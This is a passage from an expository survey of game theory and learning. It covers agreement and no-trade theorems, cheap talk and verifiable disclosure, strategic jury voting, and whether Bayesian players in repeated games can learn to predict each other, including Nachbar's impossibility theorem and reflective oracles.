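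Two recent papers change other parts of the set-up. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a limit on how far apart posteriors can be when they are only approximately common knowledge, for example because communication is noisy. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), agents announce which action they expect to be best instead of a probability. They may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits even in games with low communication complexity, where a better-designed protocol could be short.

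### Doubts about the common prior and about honesty

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise a prior but not which prior to start from, so two people could both be consistent and still disagree forever. Aaronson describes a reply by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who argue that if Ann and Bob have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their schooling. Before that influence they had the same prior, so their apparent difference in priors is a difference in experience. If the difference goes back to their genes, Ann can ask why she should trust a prior that she would not have had with different genes.

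This makes it uncomfortable for Ann to insist on her own prior, but it doesn't give her one that Bob must share. To decide how far her genes may have misled her, she needs a prior about that too, and Bob's may be different. But Ziv Hellman showed in 2013 that the theorem still holds approximately when two agents' priors are close in a suitable sense, so posteriors that are common knowledge must be close too.

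Honesty is a separate assumption. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage reproduced on Econlib, describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. A stated opinion is such a summary only if it is sincere. If Ann could gain by exaggerating, her announcement doesn't make her posterior common knowledge, and neither the theorem nor the dialogue that leads to it applies.

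### Why an offer to bet is bad news

Betting on an opinion is one way to show that it is sincere. But if Ann offers Bob a bet, he should consider what she knows that makes her want it.

Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) gives an example that fits a bet on the price of grain. The crop is in one of five conditions, and the table gives the prior probability of each combination of condition and price change.

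| Condition of the crop | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann learns from her report whether the condition is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Bob learns from his whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Under the proposed bet, Bob pays Ann a dollar if the price rises, and she pays him a dollar if it falls. The condition is 3. Ann thinks it is 3 or 4, so she gives a rise a probability of 0.20/0.30 = 2/3. Bob thinks it is 2 or 3, so he gives a fall a probability of 2/3. If they reason no further, both accept.

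Ann might check whether she can learn anything from Bob's acceptance. He gives a fall probability 2/3 in condition 3 and 5/9 in condition 4. He would want the bet in both cases, so she learns nothing and still accepts. This one step of reasoning about Bob isn't enough to protect her.

Further reasoning removes Ann's reason to bet. In condition 1, Bob knows that a rise has a probability of 0.8 and refuses. So when Ann's report is "1 or 2", she knows that Bob will accept only in condition 2, where a fall has a probability of 3/4, and she should refuse. Similarly, Ann refuses in condition 5, so Bob should refuse when his report is "4 or 5". Ann's actual report is "3 or 4", so she can expect Bob to accept only in condition 3, where a rise and a fall are equally likely. She therefore expects to gain nothing from the bet, and she refuses if she dislikes risk even slightly.

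The general proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose Ann and Bob share a prior, and it is common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet. Then each expects to gain in each of their own cells within the set of states that a chain of steps can reach, and so expects to gain on average over the whole set. This is impossible, because the other loses every dollar that one wins, so under the shared prior their average gains over that set must add up to zero.

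Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers trade in general and doesn't need a fully common prior. Traders may disagree about how likely the price is to rise, as long as they agree on how likely each piece of private information would be if the price rose and if it fell. They must also dislike risk or be neutral towards it, and must have used up all the gains from trade before the private information arrived. If it is then common knowledge that a trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, nobody strictly gains from it. Prices may still move, and Milgrom and Stokey show that the change can reveal everything the traders jointly know, even if nobody trades.

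They used this to reject the argument that a trader who is small relative to the market can profit from private information at unchanged prices. In their model, any attempt to do so reveals the information. Real traders speculate, so at least one assumption must fail in practice. Some people sell because they need cash or want insurance, which lets an informed trader sell without being identified. Some traders may reason only one step ahead, as Ann did when she checked Bob's acceptance. Traders may also have different priors. Yossi Feinberg and Dov Samet later proved that, under suitable technical conditions, agents lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that they commonly know to favour each side.

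### What a biased adviser can convey

Ann and Bob have opposite interests in a bet, but an adviser's interests usually partly overlap with those of the person being advised. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much such an adviser can convey when lying carries no direct penalty.

Suppose Ann knows how much money a project needs, and Bob decides its budget. Bob considers every need between 0 and 1 (in millions of dollars) equally likely. He wants the budget to equal the need, while Ann wants it to exceed the need by 0.1, which is her *bias*. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the budget they want.

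Ann can't report the exact need in equilibrium. If Bob believed her, she would add 0.1 to every figure. If he subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2, and so on. She can still convey something by being vague. Suppose she says only "small" or "large", with the dividing line at a need of *c*. Bob responds to "small" with the middle of the lower interval, *c*/2, and to "large" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + *c*)/2. At the dividing line Ann must be indifferent between the two words, so the budget she wants there, *c* + 0.1, must lie halfway between his two responses:

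*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.3.

Bob therefore sets a budget of 0.15 when Ann says "small" and 0.65 when she says "large". If the need is 0.2, Ann wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "small". Bob can believe her messages because exaggerating would raise the budget much further than she wants.

Ann can convey only two meanings to Bob, however many words she uses. The same calculation shows that at any dividing line, the upper interval must be longer than the lower one by four times the bias, or 0.4. With three intervals, the second would be longer than 0.4 and the third longer than 0.8, so they wouldn't fit between 0 and 1. For a bias of *b*, the dividing line between two messages is at 1/2 − 2*b*. This reaches 0 when *b* is 0.25, so Bob learns nothing if the bias is 0.25 or more.

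The vagueness costs both of them, as the expected losses show.

| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Bob's expected loss | Ann's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bob learns nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Ann says "small" or "large" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Bob lets Ann set the budget | 0.010 | 0 |
| Ann is bound to report the exact need | 0 | 0.010 |

Before Ann learns the need, she would want to commit to reporting it truthfully. If she can't, she ends up worse off, because Bob expects her to be tempted to misreport it and allows for that. Bob would also do better to let Ann decide than to ask for her advice and decide himself.

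Crawford and Sobel proved that the same pattern holds much more generally. In every equilibrium, the adviser divides the possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the actual one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem. In one of these equilibria, which always exists, Bob ignores whatever Ann says. She then has no reason to make her words informative, and if they are uninformative, he is right to ignore them.

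### Evidence that can be checked

Ann's difficulty disappears if she has documents that prove how much the project needs. She can hide them but can't forge them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such *verifiable disclosure* to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 and contrasts it with cheap talk.

Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which buyers think is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Buyers pay the quality they expect, and the seller can show a genuine test certificate or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with quality above 50 would show their certificates. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's quality to be between 0 and 50 and pay 25, so sellers above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only a seller with quality 0 has no reason to disclose, and buyers take silence to mean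 a quality of 0. Economists call this *unravelling*. The same happens with Ann's budget. If Bob takes silence to mean that the project needs nothing, Ann proves exactly how much it needs, so he learns the amount despite her bias.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. If a certificate costs the seller 10, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent and receive 10, the average quality in that range. A seller at exactly 20 gets 10 either way.

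It also stops early if the seller may have nothing to show. Suppose half of all sellers never had their product tested and can't prove it. A silent seller may then simply have no test result, so buyers don't assume the worst. In equilibrium they pay about 41 for a product without a certificate, and sellers who know their quality is below 41 stay silent because buyers can't tell them from untested sellers. As untested sellers become rarer, this price falls towards 0.

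The argument also requires a seller who always wants buyers to think the quality is higher. If some speakers want to appear higher and others lower, and the listener can't tell which kind they face, no single interpretation of silence is the worst for all of them. The argument also fails if buyers infer nothing from silence. If they go on paying 50, every seller whose quality is below 50 has a reason to keep quiet.

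### Jurors who want the same thing

In the cases so far, agents withheld the truth because they disagreed about how to act on it. When a voting rule combines their reports, agents may not report honestly even if their aims are identical.

Three jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and they consider the two errors equally bad. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror receives an independent private signal that is right with probability 0.8. They vote without talking and convict only if all three vote guilty.

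Carol's signal points to innocence, which on its own puts the probability of guilt at 0.2. But her vote changes the verdict only if both of the others vote guilty, and if they vote honestly, that means they both received guilty signals. Each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by four and her innocent signal divides them by four, so in that case the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability of guilt is 0.8. She should therefore vote guilty despite her own signal.

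The others can reason in the same way, so honest voting isn't an equilibrium. Nor is it an equilibrium for all jurors to always vote guilty, because Carol could then infer nothing from the others' votes and should follow her own signal. In the symmetric equilibrium between these extremes, jurors with a guilty signal always vote guilty, and those with an innocent signal vote guilty with probability 2/7.

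Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimity rule, though meant to protect the innocent, can lead strategic jurors to convict innocent defendants often and acquit guilty ones often. The table applies their reasoning to juries of three and twelve with the same signals.

| Jury and rule | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Three jurors, unanimity, honest votes | 0.8% | 48.8% |
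| Three jurors, unanimity, equilibrium | 7.9% | 37.0% |
| Three jurors, majority, honest votes | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Twelve jurors, unanimity, equilibrium | 13.9% | 37.2% |
| Twelve jurors, seven votes to convict, honest votes | 0.4% | 1.9% |

With three jurors, unanimity still leads to fewer convictions of innocent people than majority rule, but with twelve it leads to far more than a seven-vote rule does, and more than it did with three. Strategic voting serves the jurors' common aim. With three jurors, it lowers the average error rate under unanimity from 24.8 to 22.5 percent by compensating for a rule that gives too much weight to a single vote for innocence. Under majority rule with three jurors, Carol's vote matters only when the other two split. Their votes then cancel out, so she can follow her signal.

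The result also depends on how sure jurors want to be before they convict. If Carol would convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9, then 0.8 isn't enough and she votes honestly. With one more juror, she would vote to convict despite her innocent signal, because three guilty signals against her innocent one put the probability of guilt at about 0.94.

Real jurors talk before they vote. If the three jurors first tell each other their signals, none has a reason to lie, since they all want the same verdict for the same evidence. They can then all vote for whichever verdict at least two signals favour, and unanimity works as well as majority rule. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds either communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model, and finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly in these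 versions, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. But if jurors need different degrees of certainty to convict, they face the adviser's problem again, because one who is readier to convict may gain by overstating the evidence of guilt.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the model on groups of three and six, under majority rule and unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own signal pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The model explained individual votes well but predicted the groups' decisions less accurately.

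## Predicting an agent who is predicting you

An agent that can't rely on what others report can still watch what they do. In a repeated game, Ann sees how Bob plays each round. But Bob is also learning from Ann's play, and his next action depends on what he expects her to do, so her forecasts of his actions may not improve with time the way a farmer's forecasts of frost do.

### A forecast that is wrong in every round

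No forecasting method works against every opponent. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof, retold here with coins. A *forecasting rule* takes the history of play and gives a probability that Bob will show heads in the next round. Whatever rule Ann uses, Bob has a strategy that shows heads when the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. Against this strategy, Ann's forecast is off by at least 1/2 in every round. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*.

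Suppose Ann forecasts the probability of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by two more than the number of rounds so far. Her first forecast is 1/2, so Bob, following the contrary strategy, shows heads. Her forecast rises to 2/3, and he shows tails. She then forecasts 1/2 and he shows heads, and she forecasts 3/5 and he shows tails. Bob is just alternating, and Ann never notices. She could switch to a rule that detects alternation, but that rule also has a contrary strategy.

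Bob can do this without reading Ann's mind, because the contrary strategy is a fixed plan that depends only on the history of play. He might be using it by accident. Nachbar's informal explanation of why no rule can cover every case is that Ann has only countably many finite histories to learn from, while Bob's play could continue in uncountably many ways.

If Ann is a Bayesian, her prior over Bob's strategies must give the contrary strategy a probability of exactly 0. Suppose her prior gave that strategy 1/100. She would then give the sequence of actions it produces a prior probability of at least 1/100, however long the game lasted. But in each round her forecast gives at most 1/2 to the action that Bob shows, so after seven rounds the probability of the whole sequence is at most 1/128. Any other positive probability leads to the same contradiction.

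### The grain of truth

Ann only needs to be able to predict the strategy that Bob is using, not every strategy. Her prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives that strategy a positive probability, however small. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games with discounting in which both players have such priors, choose best responses to them, and update them by Bayes' rule. They proved that both players learn to predict the rest of the game, and that their play comes to resemble that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

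The argument about the contrary strategy also shows why a grain of truth leads to accurate forecasts. If Ann gives Bob's actual strategy a prior probability of 1/100 and that strategy never randomizes, her forecast can give his action a probability below 1/2 in at most six rounds. If he does randomize, a similar calculation shows that the expected number of rounds in which her forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 230. Both limits hold however she distributes the other 99 percent of her prior.

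Accurate forecasts of play don't guarantee that the players' strategies form an equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best response to forecasts that are accurate for the actions both players actually take, but Ann may be wrong about how Bob would respond if she did something else. Kalai and Lehrer showed that there is nevertheless an equilibrium with nearly the same path of play, in which each player would respond to unexpected moves as the other believes they would.

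*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a grain of truth is easy to obtain. One of them is grim trigger. Each of the others cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever.

Suppose that Ann and Bob each give probability 1/2 to the other using grim trigger, 1/4 to the other defecting from the first round, 1/8 to defecting from the second, and so on, and that the discount factor is 0.9. If Ann cooperates for as long as Bob does, she gets 30 if he is using grim trigger, so she expects at least 15. If she defects at once, she gets at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, which totals 14. She therefore cooperates. Each round in which Bob also cooperates raises the probability that he is using grim trigger,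 to 2/3 after one round, 4/5 after two and 0.97 after five, so cooperating remains the better choice. Ann's best response is therefore grim trigger, and Bob's prior gives it positive probability. The same holds with the roles reversed, so they cooperate forever and become increasingly confident that they will.

With a more pessimistic prior, Ann might plan to defect from some fixed round onwards, but that strategy is in the set too. Leike and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. If Bob might be using tit-for-tat, Ann can do better by trying to cooperate again after a run of mutual defection, and no strategy in the enlarged set does that. They regard this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

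### Nachbar's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes a grain of truth, but it isn't clear how the players would come to have one. Nachbar asked whether caution could provide it, since a player who takes a wide enough range of strategies seriously might include the one the other player is using.

He supposes that each player has a set of *conventional* strategies. The players aren't restricted to these, but each uses one whenever it is among their best responses. He then considers three requirements:

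- *Conventional prediction*: whichever conventional strategies the players use, each learns to predict the other.
- *Conventional optimization*: each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to their belief.
- *Neutrality*: the choice of conventional strategies doesn't already favour an equilibrium.

The first two requirements would complete the theory, because both players would choose conventional strategies, learn to predict each other and approach equilibrium by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. A conventional set that contains only the strategies of one equilibrium meets both requirements, but it assumes what the theory is supposed to explain. Neutrality is meant to exclude such sets.

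Nachbar defines neutrality by five conditions. The conventional set must not depend on payoffs. It must treat both players alike, and all actions alike. If a strategy is conventional, so is any strategy made by swapping or replacing its actions, such as playing tails wherever the original plays heads. Giving a player more actions must not shrink the set. For every conventional strategy that randomizes, the set must also contain a non-random one that takes only actions the original might have taken. The strategies that depend only on the last five rounds and the strategies that a computer program can carry out each form a neutral set.

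The theorem applies to games in which neither player has a *weakly dominant* action, an action at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs satisfy both conventional prediction and conventional optimization for any neutral set. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, this is true no matter how patient the players are.

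One of Nachbar's examples is matching pennies with three conventional strategies: always show heads, always show tails, and toss a fair coin in every round. Ann and Bob each give all three a positive probability. Conventional prediction holds, because a player who faces "always heads" sees a long run of heads and comes to expect more. A player who can learn this should also act on it, but none of the three strategies responds to the opponent's play. Ann wins if the coins match, so one best response for her is to show, in every later round, whatever Bob showed in the first, and one for Bob is to keep showing the opposite of what Ann showed in the first.

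If they play this way, one of them loses every round from the second onwards. Suppose both show heads in the first round. Ann then shows heads forever and Bob shows tails forever. Bob predicts her correctly. Ann has seen one head followed by tails, which neither constant strategy could produce, so she becomes certain that Bob is tossing a coin. She is still certain after a hundred tails in a row. Heads and tails do equally well against a coin, so she has no reason to switch.

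The general argument also begins with a strategy for Ann, which can be any definite strategy that is conventional for her in matching pennies. Bob could use the same strategy with the actions swapped, so that he shows tails whenever she shows heads, and heads whenever she shows tails. By neutrality, this strategy is conventional for him, so conventional prediction requires that she could learn to predict it. But if she did, she would foresee that her strategy would lose every round, while tossing a coin would average 0. Her strategy is therefore not a best response to her belief. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls Bob's strategy the *evil twin* of hers. Her strategy can be optimal only if she is so sure she isn't facing its evil twin that she could never learn to predict it.

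Enlarging the conventional set doesn't solve the problem. If the set consists of the strategies that remember five rounds, none of them is a best response to a belief that covers them all. If it consists of every strategy a computer program can carry out, no program is a best response to such a belief. If it consists of all possible strategies, it contains the best responses, but the diagonal argument rules out prediction.

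Nachbar argues that Ann can't escape by randomizing. A fair coin never loses on average, but that doesn't make it optimal. A randomizing strategy is a best response only if every definite strategy it could produce is also a best response, just as players in equilibrium mix only between equally good actions. Neutrality requires at least one of those definite strategies to be conventional, and its evil twin shows that it isn't a best response. In the example with three strategies, tossing a coin is optimal for Ann only if she gives no probability to "always heads" or "always tails", because if she thinks there is even a slight chance of either, she should watch for it.

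The first version of the theorem largely left open the case where players both randomize and accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. Nachbar later showed that the theorem still holds in this case, provided that each player's strategy must be nearly optimal after every history the player considers possible. The later version also replaces neutrality with a weaker combination of caution and symmetry.

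Chicken shows how hard it is for players to respect each other's intelligence. Nachbar considers the principle that if a strategy is optimal for me, I should think it possible that my opponent is using it too. In a game like Chicken, with impatient drivers, the evil twin of any definite strategy is an exact copy of it. If Ann learned to predict a copy of herself, she would foresee both of them swerving, when she would rather go straight, or both going straight, when she would rather swerve. No definite strategy is therefore a best response to a belief that would let her learn to predict its copy. (With patient drivers this argument fails, since two copies can keep swerving under the threat of punishment.)

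Players who can't follow this principle have to underestimate each other in some respect. Suppose Ann and Bob are each certain that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, which they try to learn from experience. Each then responds to what they have seen, so neither uses a fixed probability. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other. Players in level-k models also mistakenly believe this about themselves.

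Nachbar claims only that caution can't guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail. The players' beliefs therefore have to be coordinated to some extent before the game begins. The result doesn't apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma because defection is a dominant action in each round, which is why the set containing grim trigger could include best responses to its own strategies.

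### Opponents whose tastes are unknown

A critic could reject neutrality, since sensible players may well use payoffs to decide which strategies to take seriously. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) proves a theorem that needs no assumption of this kind. It doesn't restrict the players' priors or even require the players to be Bayesian.

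In their example, Ann and Bob play matching pennies once a day for prizes. If both show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails, she buys him a Coke. If Ann shows tails and Bob shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose first that each player cares only about today's round. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which both players choose definite actions, so if both forecast well, at least one must intend to randomize and the other must foresee it.

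A rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent. Bob's tastes determine the one probability of Ann showing heads at which he is indifferent, perhaps 0.4871... His forecasting rule fixes in advance what he would forecast after each possible history, and there are only countably many histories. Because Ann's tastes are independent of his, his own tastes give him no information about what she will do, so they don't affect these forecasts. If his tastes come from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these forecasts exactly equals the critical number is 0. The same is true of Ann. So with probability 1, neither ever randomizes, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

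James Jordan had already used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players can't learn mixed equilibria. Patient players are harder to deal with. They can respond to each other in elaborate patterns without randomizing, and their indifference involves the whole future of the game instead of one round. Foster and Young assume that both players forecast well and derive a contradiction in three stages:

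1. If both forecast well over a long stretch, their expected payoffs nearly add up to zero, because one player's win is almost exactly the other's loss. Each can secure about zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect much more than that.
2. If either were nearly certain to show a particular side, the other would foresee it and expect a clear gain. Both must therefore randomize in every round of the stretch.
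3. Each must then be indifferent between showing heads throughout the stretch and showing tails throughout it. If the stretch is long enough, raising the player's payoffs from one of these actions always widens the gap in its favour. At most one value of those payoffs makes the player indifferent, and the probability of drawing exactly that value is 0.

The theorem covers two-player games with exactly opposed interests in which both players play all their actions with positive probability in every equilibrium. Before play begins, a small random amount is added once to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution that both players know. Each player sees only their own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational, may have any discount rate, and learn only from the actions they observe. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that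 at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never comes close to equilibrium.

This is a strong conclusion because Foster and Young use a lenient test of prediction, which allows bad forecasts as long as the average squared error tends to 0. A corollary extends a weaker form of the result to every finite game. If the additions to the payoffs are normally distributed, there is a positive probability that they turn the game into one where prediction fails.

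How much this failure matters depends on what we expect of a forecast. Foster and Young ask Ann to predict what this particular Bob intends to do, which depends on tastes she can't observe. Nachbar thinks this can be too demanding when payoffs are private. It is more suitable to require that she learn how Bob's behaviour depends on his tastes. A forecast close to 50 percent can then be right given what she knows, even if someone who knew his tastes could predict his action with certainty. An outsider may also find the players' average behaviour quite regular. Foster and Young mention a simple learning rule under which the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium of matching pennies, although neither player learns to predict the other.

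The theorem also assumes that players optimize exactly. A player who accepts a tiny loss can randomize when only nearly indifferent between actions. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) describes how Yuichi Noguchi used this to construct priors for nearly optimal Bayesian players. With these priors, the players approach an approximate equilibrium in any finite game with randomly perturbed payoffs, as long as their strategies aren't too complex.

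### Learning only what a rational opponent would do

Norman himself replies to Nachbar's theorem. In Hi-Lo, the evil twin of "always High" is "always Low". If Bob plays Low forever while Ann plays High, each gets 0, so both would like to change. Norman says of a similar pair that the twin is evil to himself as well. Two optimizing players who had learned to predict each other would never produce this pattern of play, so Ann doesn't need to be able to learn it.

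Norman therefore requires only that players can learn to predict the play that results when both choose nearly optimal strategies from the conventional set. He proves that if such strategies exist, this weaker requirement is enough for play to approach an approximate equilibrium.

He shows that both conditions can hold in coordination games such as Hi-Lo. Suppose that players know a limit on how many rounds their opponent remembers, and consider all strategies within that limit equally likely. If the limit is high enough, these include nearly optimal strategies that randomize until the players happen to match and then repeat the same action. Once the players have matched, they have no reason to stop. Some strategies in the set would keep mismatching forever, but these two players will never do this. The players must know a limit on memory because, without one, a strategy that looks familiar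 now could do something entirely new in the distant future.

The reply fails in matching pennies because Bob wins by doing the opposite of what Ann wants. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius", since the strategy that defeats Ann is also good for him. The table shows how the two versions of the theorem apply to the games used so far.

| Game | If players must be able to learn every conventional strategy | If they need only learn nearly optimal play |
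|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Theorem does not apply | Theorem does not apply |
| Hi-Lo | Conflict, however patient the players are | No conflict, for suitable beliefs |
| Chicken | Conflict if the players are impatient | Theorem does not apply |
| Matching pennies | Conflict, however patient the players are | Conflict if the players are impatient |

For matching pennies, Norman also proves that the conflict remains however patient the players are, if all the nearly optimal strategies give positive probability to both actions after every history. His results and those of Foster and Young both show that Bayesian players can learn to settle on a definite pair of actions, but have trouble learning an equilibrium in which they must stay unpredictable to each other.

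### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues instead kept the requirement of a grain of truth and looked for a large set of strategies that contains its own best responses. Nachbar's theorem implies that the strategies ordinary computer programs can carry out don't form such a set, so Leike and colleagues gave the programs access to an extra device, called a *reflective oracle*.

The programs can flip coins, and each outputs 0 or 1 or runs forever. An *oracle* is an imaginary black box that gives programs answers they can't compute themselves. Each question to this oracle is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number *p*. That program may use the same oracle, so some questions are about the oracle's own answers.

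An oracle is reflective if it answers yes whenever the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and no whenever the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose at random. Neither condition holds when the probability of a 1 is exactly *p*, and this can also happen when the program may run forever.

The oracle's freedom to randomize prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The program can ask about itself because a standard technique lets it obtain its own code. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1.

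Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *a*, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If *a* is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer no, which contradicts *a* being above 1/2. If *a* is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, which is also a contradiction. So *a* must be 1/2, in which case the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the conditions allow any answer, including a random one.

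This program is the contrary strategy from the diagonal argument, with the oracle as the forecaster. An ordinary forecasting rule is always wrong about it because the program can compute the forecast and do the opposite. The oracle's answer is random, so the program can respond only to the answer it receives, and the correct forecast is 1/2. Matching pennies has the same solution for the same reason.

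An agent with this kind of oracle can forecast any program that uses the oracle. It asks about the program with different values of *p* to narrow down the point at which the answers change from yes to no. The agent can also choose a best response. To compare two actions, it constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if the first action has the higher expected payoff, and below 1/2 if the second does. It then asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If the actions are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, and so may the agent's choice.

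The agent is a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the set of strategies it is forecasting. Leike and colleagues prove that their set contains every computable strategy, along with the best responses to a broad class of priors over the set. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each one a positive probability. Two agents with such priors each have a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to them if they know the game. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) also construct a set of strategies that contains its own Bayes-optimal strategies.

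If the agents don't know the rules or the payoffs, a grain of truth isn't enough. A Bayes-optimal agent whose prior leads it to believe wrongly that an action risks a permanent loss may never try that action, and so never learn that it is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The random choices make the agent explore. If all the agents do this, they approach an approximate equilibrium in any environment that a program can describe.

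### Which premises the oracle avoids

These agents satisfy conventional prediction and conventional optimization even in matching pennies, so by Nachbar's theorem their set of strategies can't be neutral. The set meets the other conditions for neutrality, since it treats players and actions alike, ignores payoffs and allows actions to be swapped. It must therefore violate the condition that every randomizing strategy has a counterpart in the set that doesn't randomize. An ordinary program that flips coins meets this condition, because we can replace every coin flip with a fixed result and still have a program. We can't do the same with the oracle's random answers, because a program can't distinguish them from its other answers, and replacing the wrong ones would change what the program does elsewhere. In matching pennies, the agents' best responses therefore randomize in a way that no program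 in the set can imitate without randomizing.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to these agents for another reason. Its payoffs come from a continuous distribution, and the probability that any program can compute such payoffs exactly is 0. Leike and colleagues consider only environments that programs can describe, so exact indifference is possible and doesn't have to be ruled out as a coincidence.

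Everything so far depends on all the agents using the same oracle. The two conditions leave some answers open, so many different reflective oracles exist, and which one the agents share can determine how they play. Suppose Ann and Bob play a single game of Chicken. Each asks the oracle whether the other will swerve with probability greater than 2/3, then goes straight if the answer is yes and swerves if it is no. One oracle can consistently answer yes about Bob and no about Ann, so that she goes straight and he swerves. Another can do the reverse. A third can answer yes to each question with probability 1/3, which produces the mixed equilibrium. If Ann used the first oracle and Bob used the second, both would get the answer yes, go straight and crash.

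A shared oracle therefore makes the agents' beliefs fit together from the start, by selecting one equilibrium for everyone, whereas Nachbar was looking for players whose beliefs come to fit together through play. Assuming a shared oracle is weaker than assuming that each agent has a correct belief about the other's strategy, since the agents still have to learn which program they face. But two agents built separately would have no obvious reason to share an oracle, and an agent can't use its own oracle to ask about a program that consults a different one.

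The oracle also can't be built as an ordinary program. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on each of the oracle's answers. The program begins with a rough table of answers to a few questions. At each stage it adds a question, increases the precision and checks the table for inconsistencies by running the programs the questions are about for one more step. The guesses eventually reach any desired precision, but nobody can tell from the guesses when this has happened.

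An agent with limited time must act on one of the early guesses, which makes it an ordinary program, so Nachbar's later theorem applies again. In matching pennies, if a player's beliefs let it learn to predict every computable strategy, no computable strategy stays close to optimal after every history the player considers possible. An approximation to the oracle can be as accurate as we like on any fixed list of questions, but a program that uses it must either predict some computable opponents badly or sometimes do clearly worse than the best response.

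## What learning from play can reach

An agent that can't work out its opponent's strategy can still adjust its own play after seeing what happened, as a shopkeeper might raise the price of goods that sell out and cut the price of goods that don't. An agent that learns this way needs no prior over strategies, so Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether such adjustments lead to equilibrium depends on what information they use, whether they are random and which kind of equilibrium we mean.

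### Adjusting without knowing the others' payoffs

It is usually easier to see what other people do than why they do it. A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. They may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule in the following class always leads to Nash equilibrium:

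- Each player's strategy changes continuously over time. Everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs fix the direction and speed of the change, so the rule uses no randomness and no other memory of the past.
- The direction and speed vary smoothly with the current strategies.
- Every game considered has exactly one equilibrium. The players must reach it from any starting point, and small disturbances near it must die away at an exponential rate.

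The players don't have to be rational or even try to raise their payoffs. If they could use everyone's payoffs, they could easily converge by calculating the equilibrium and moving straight towards it.

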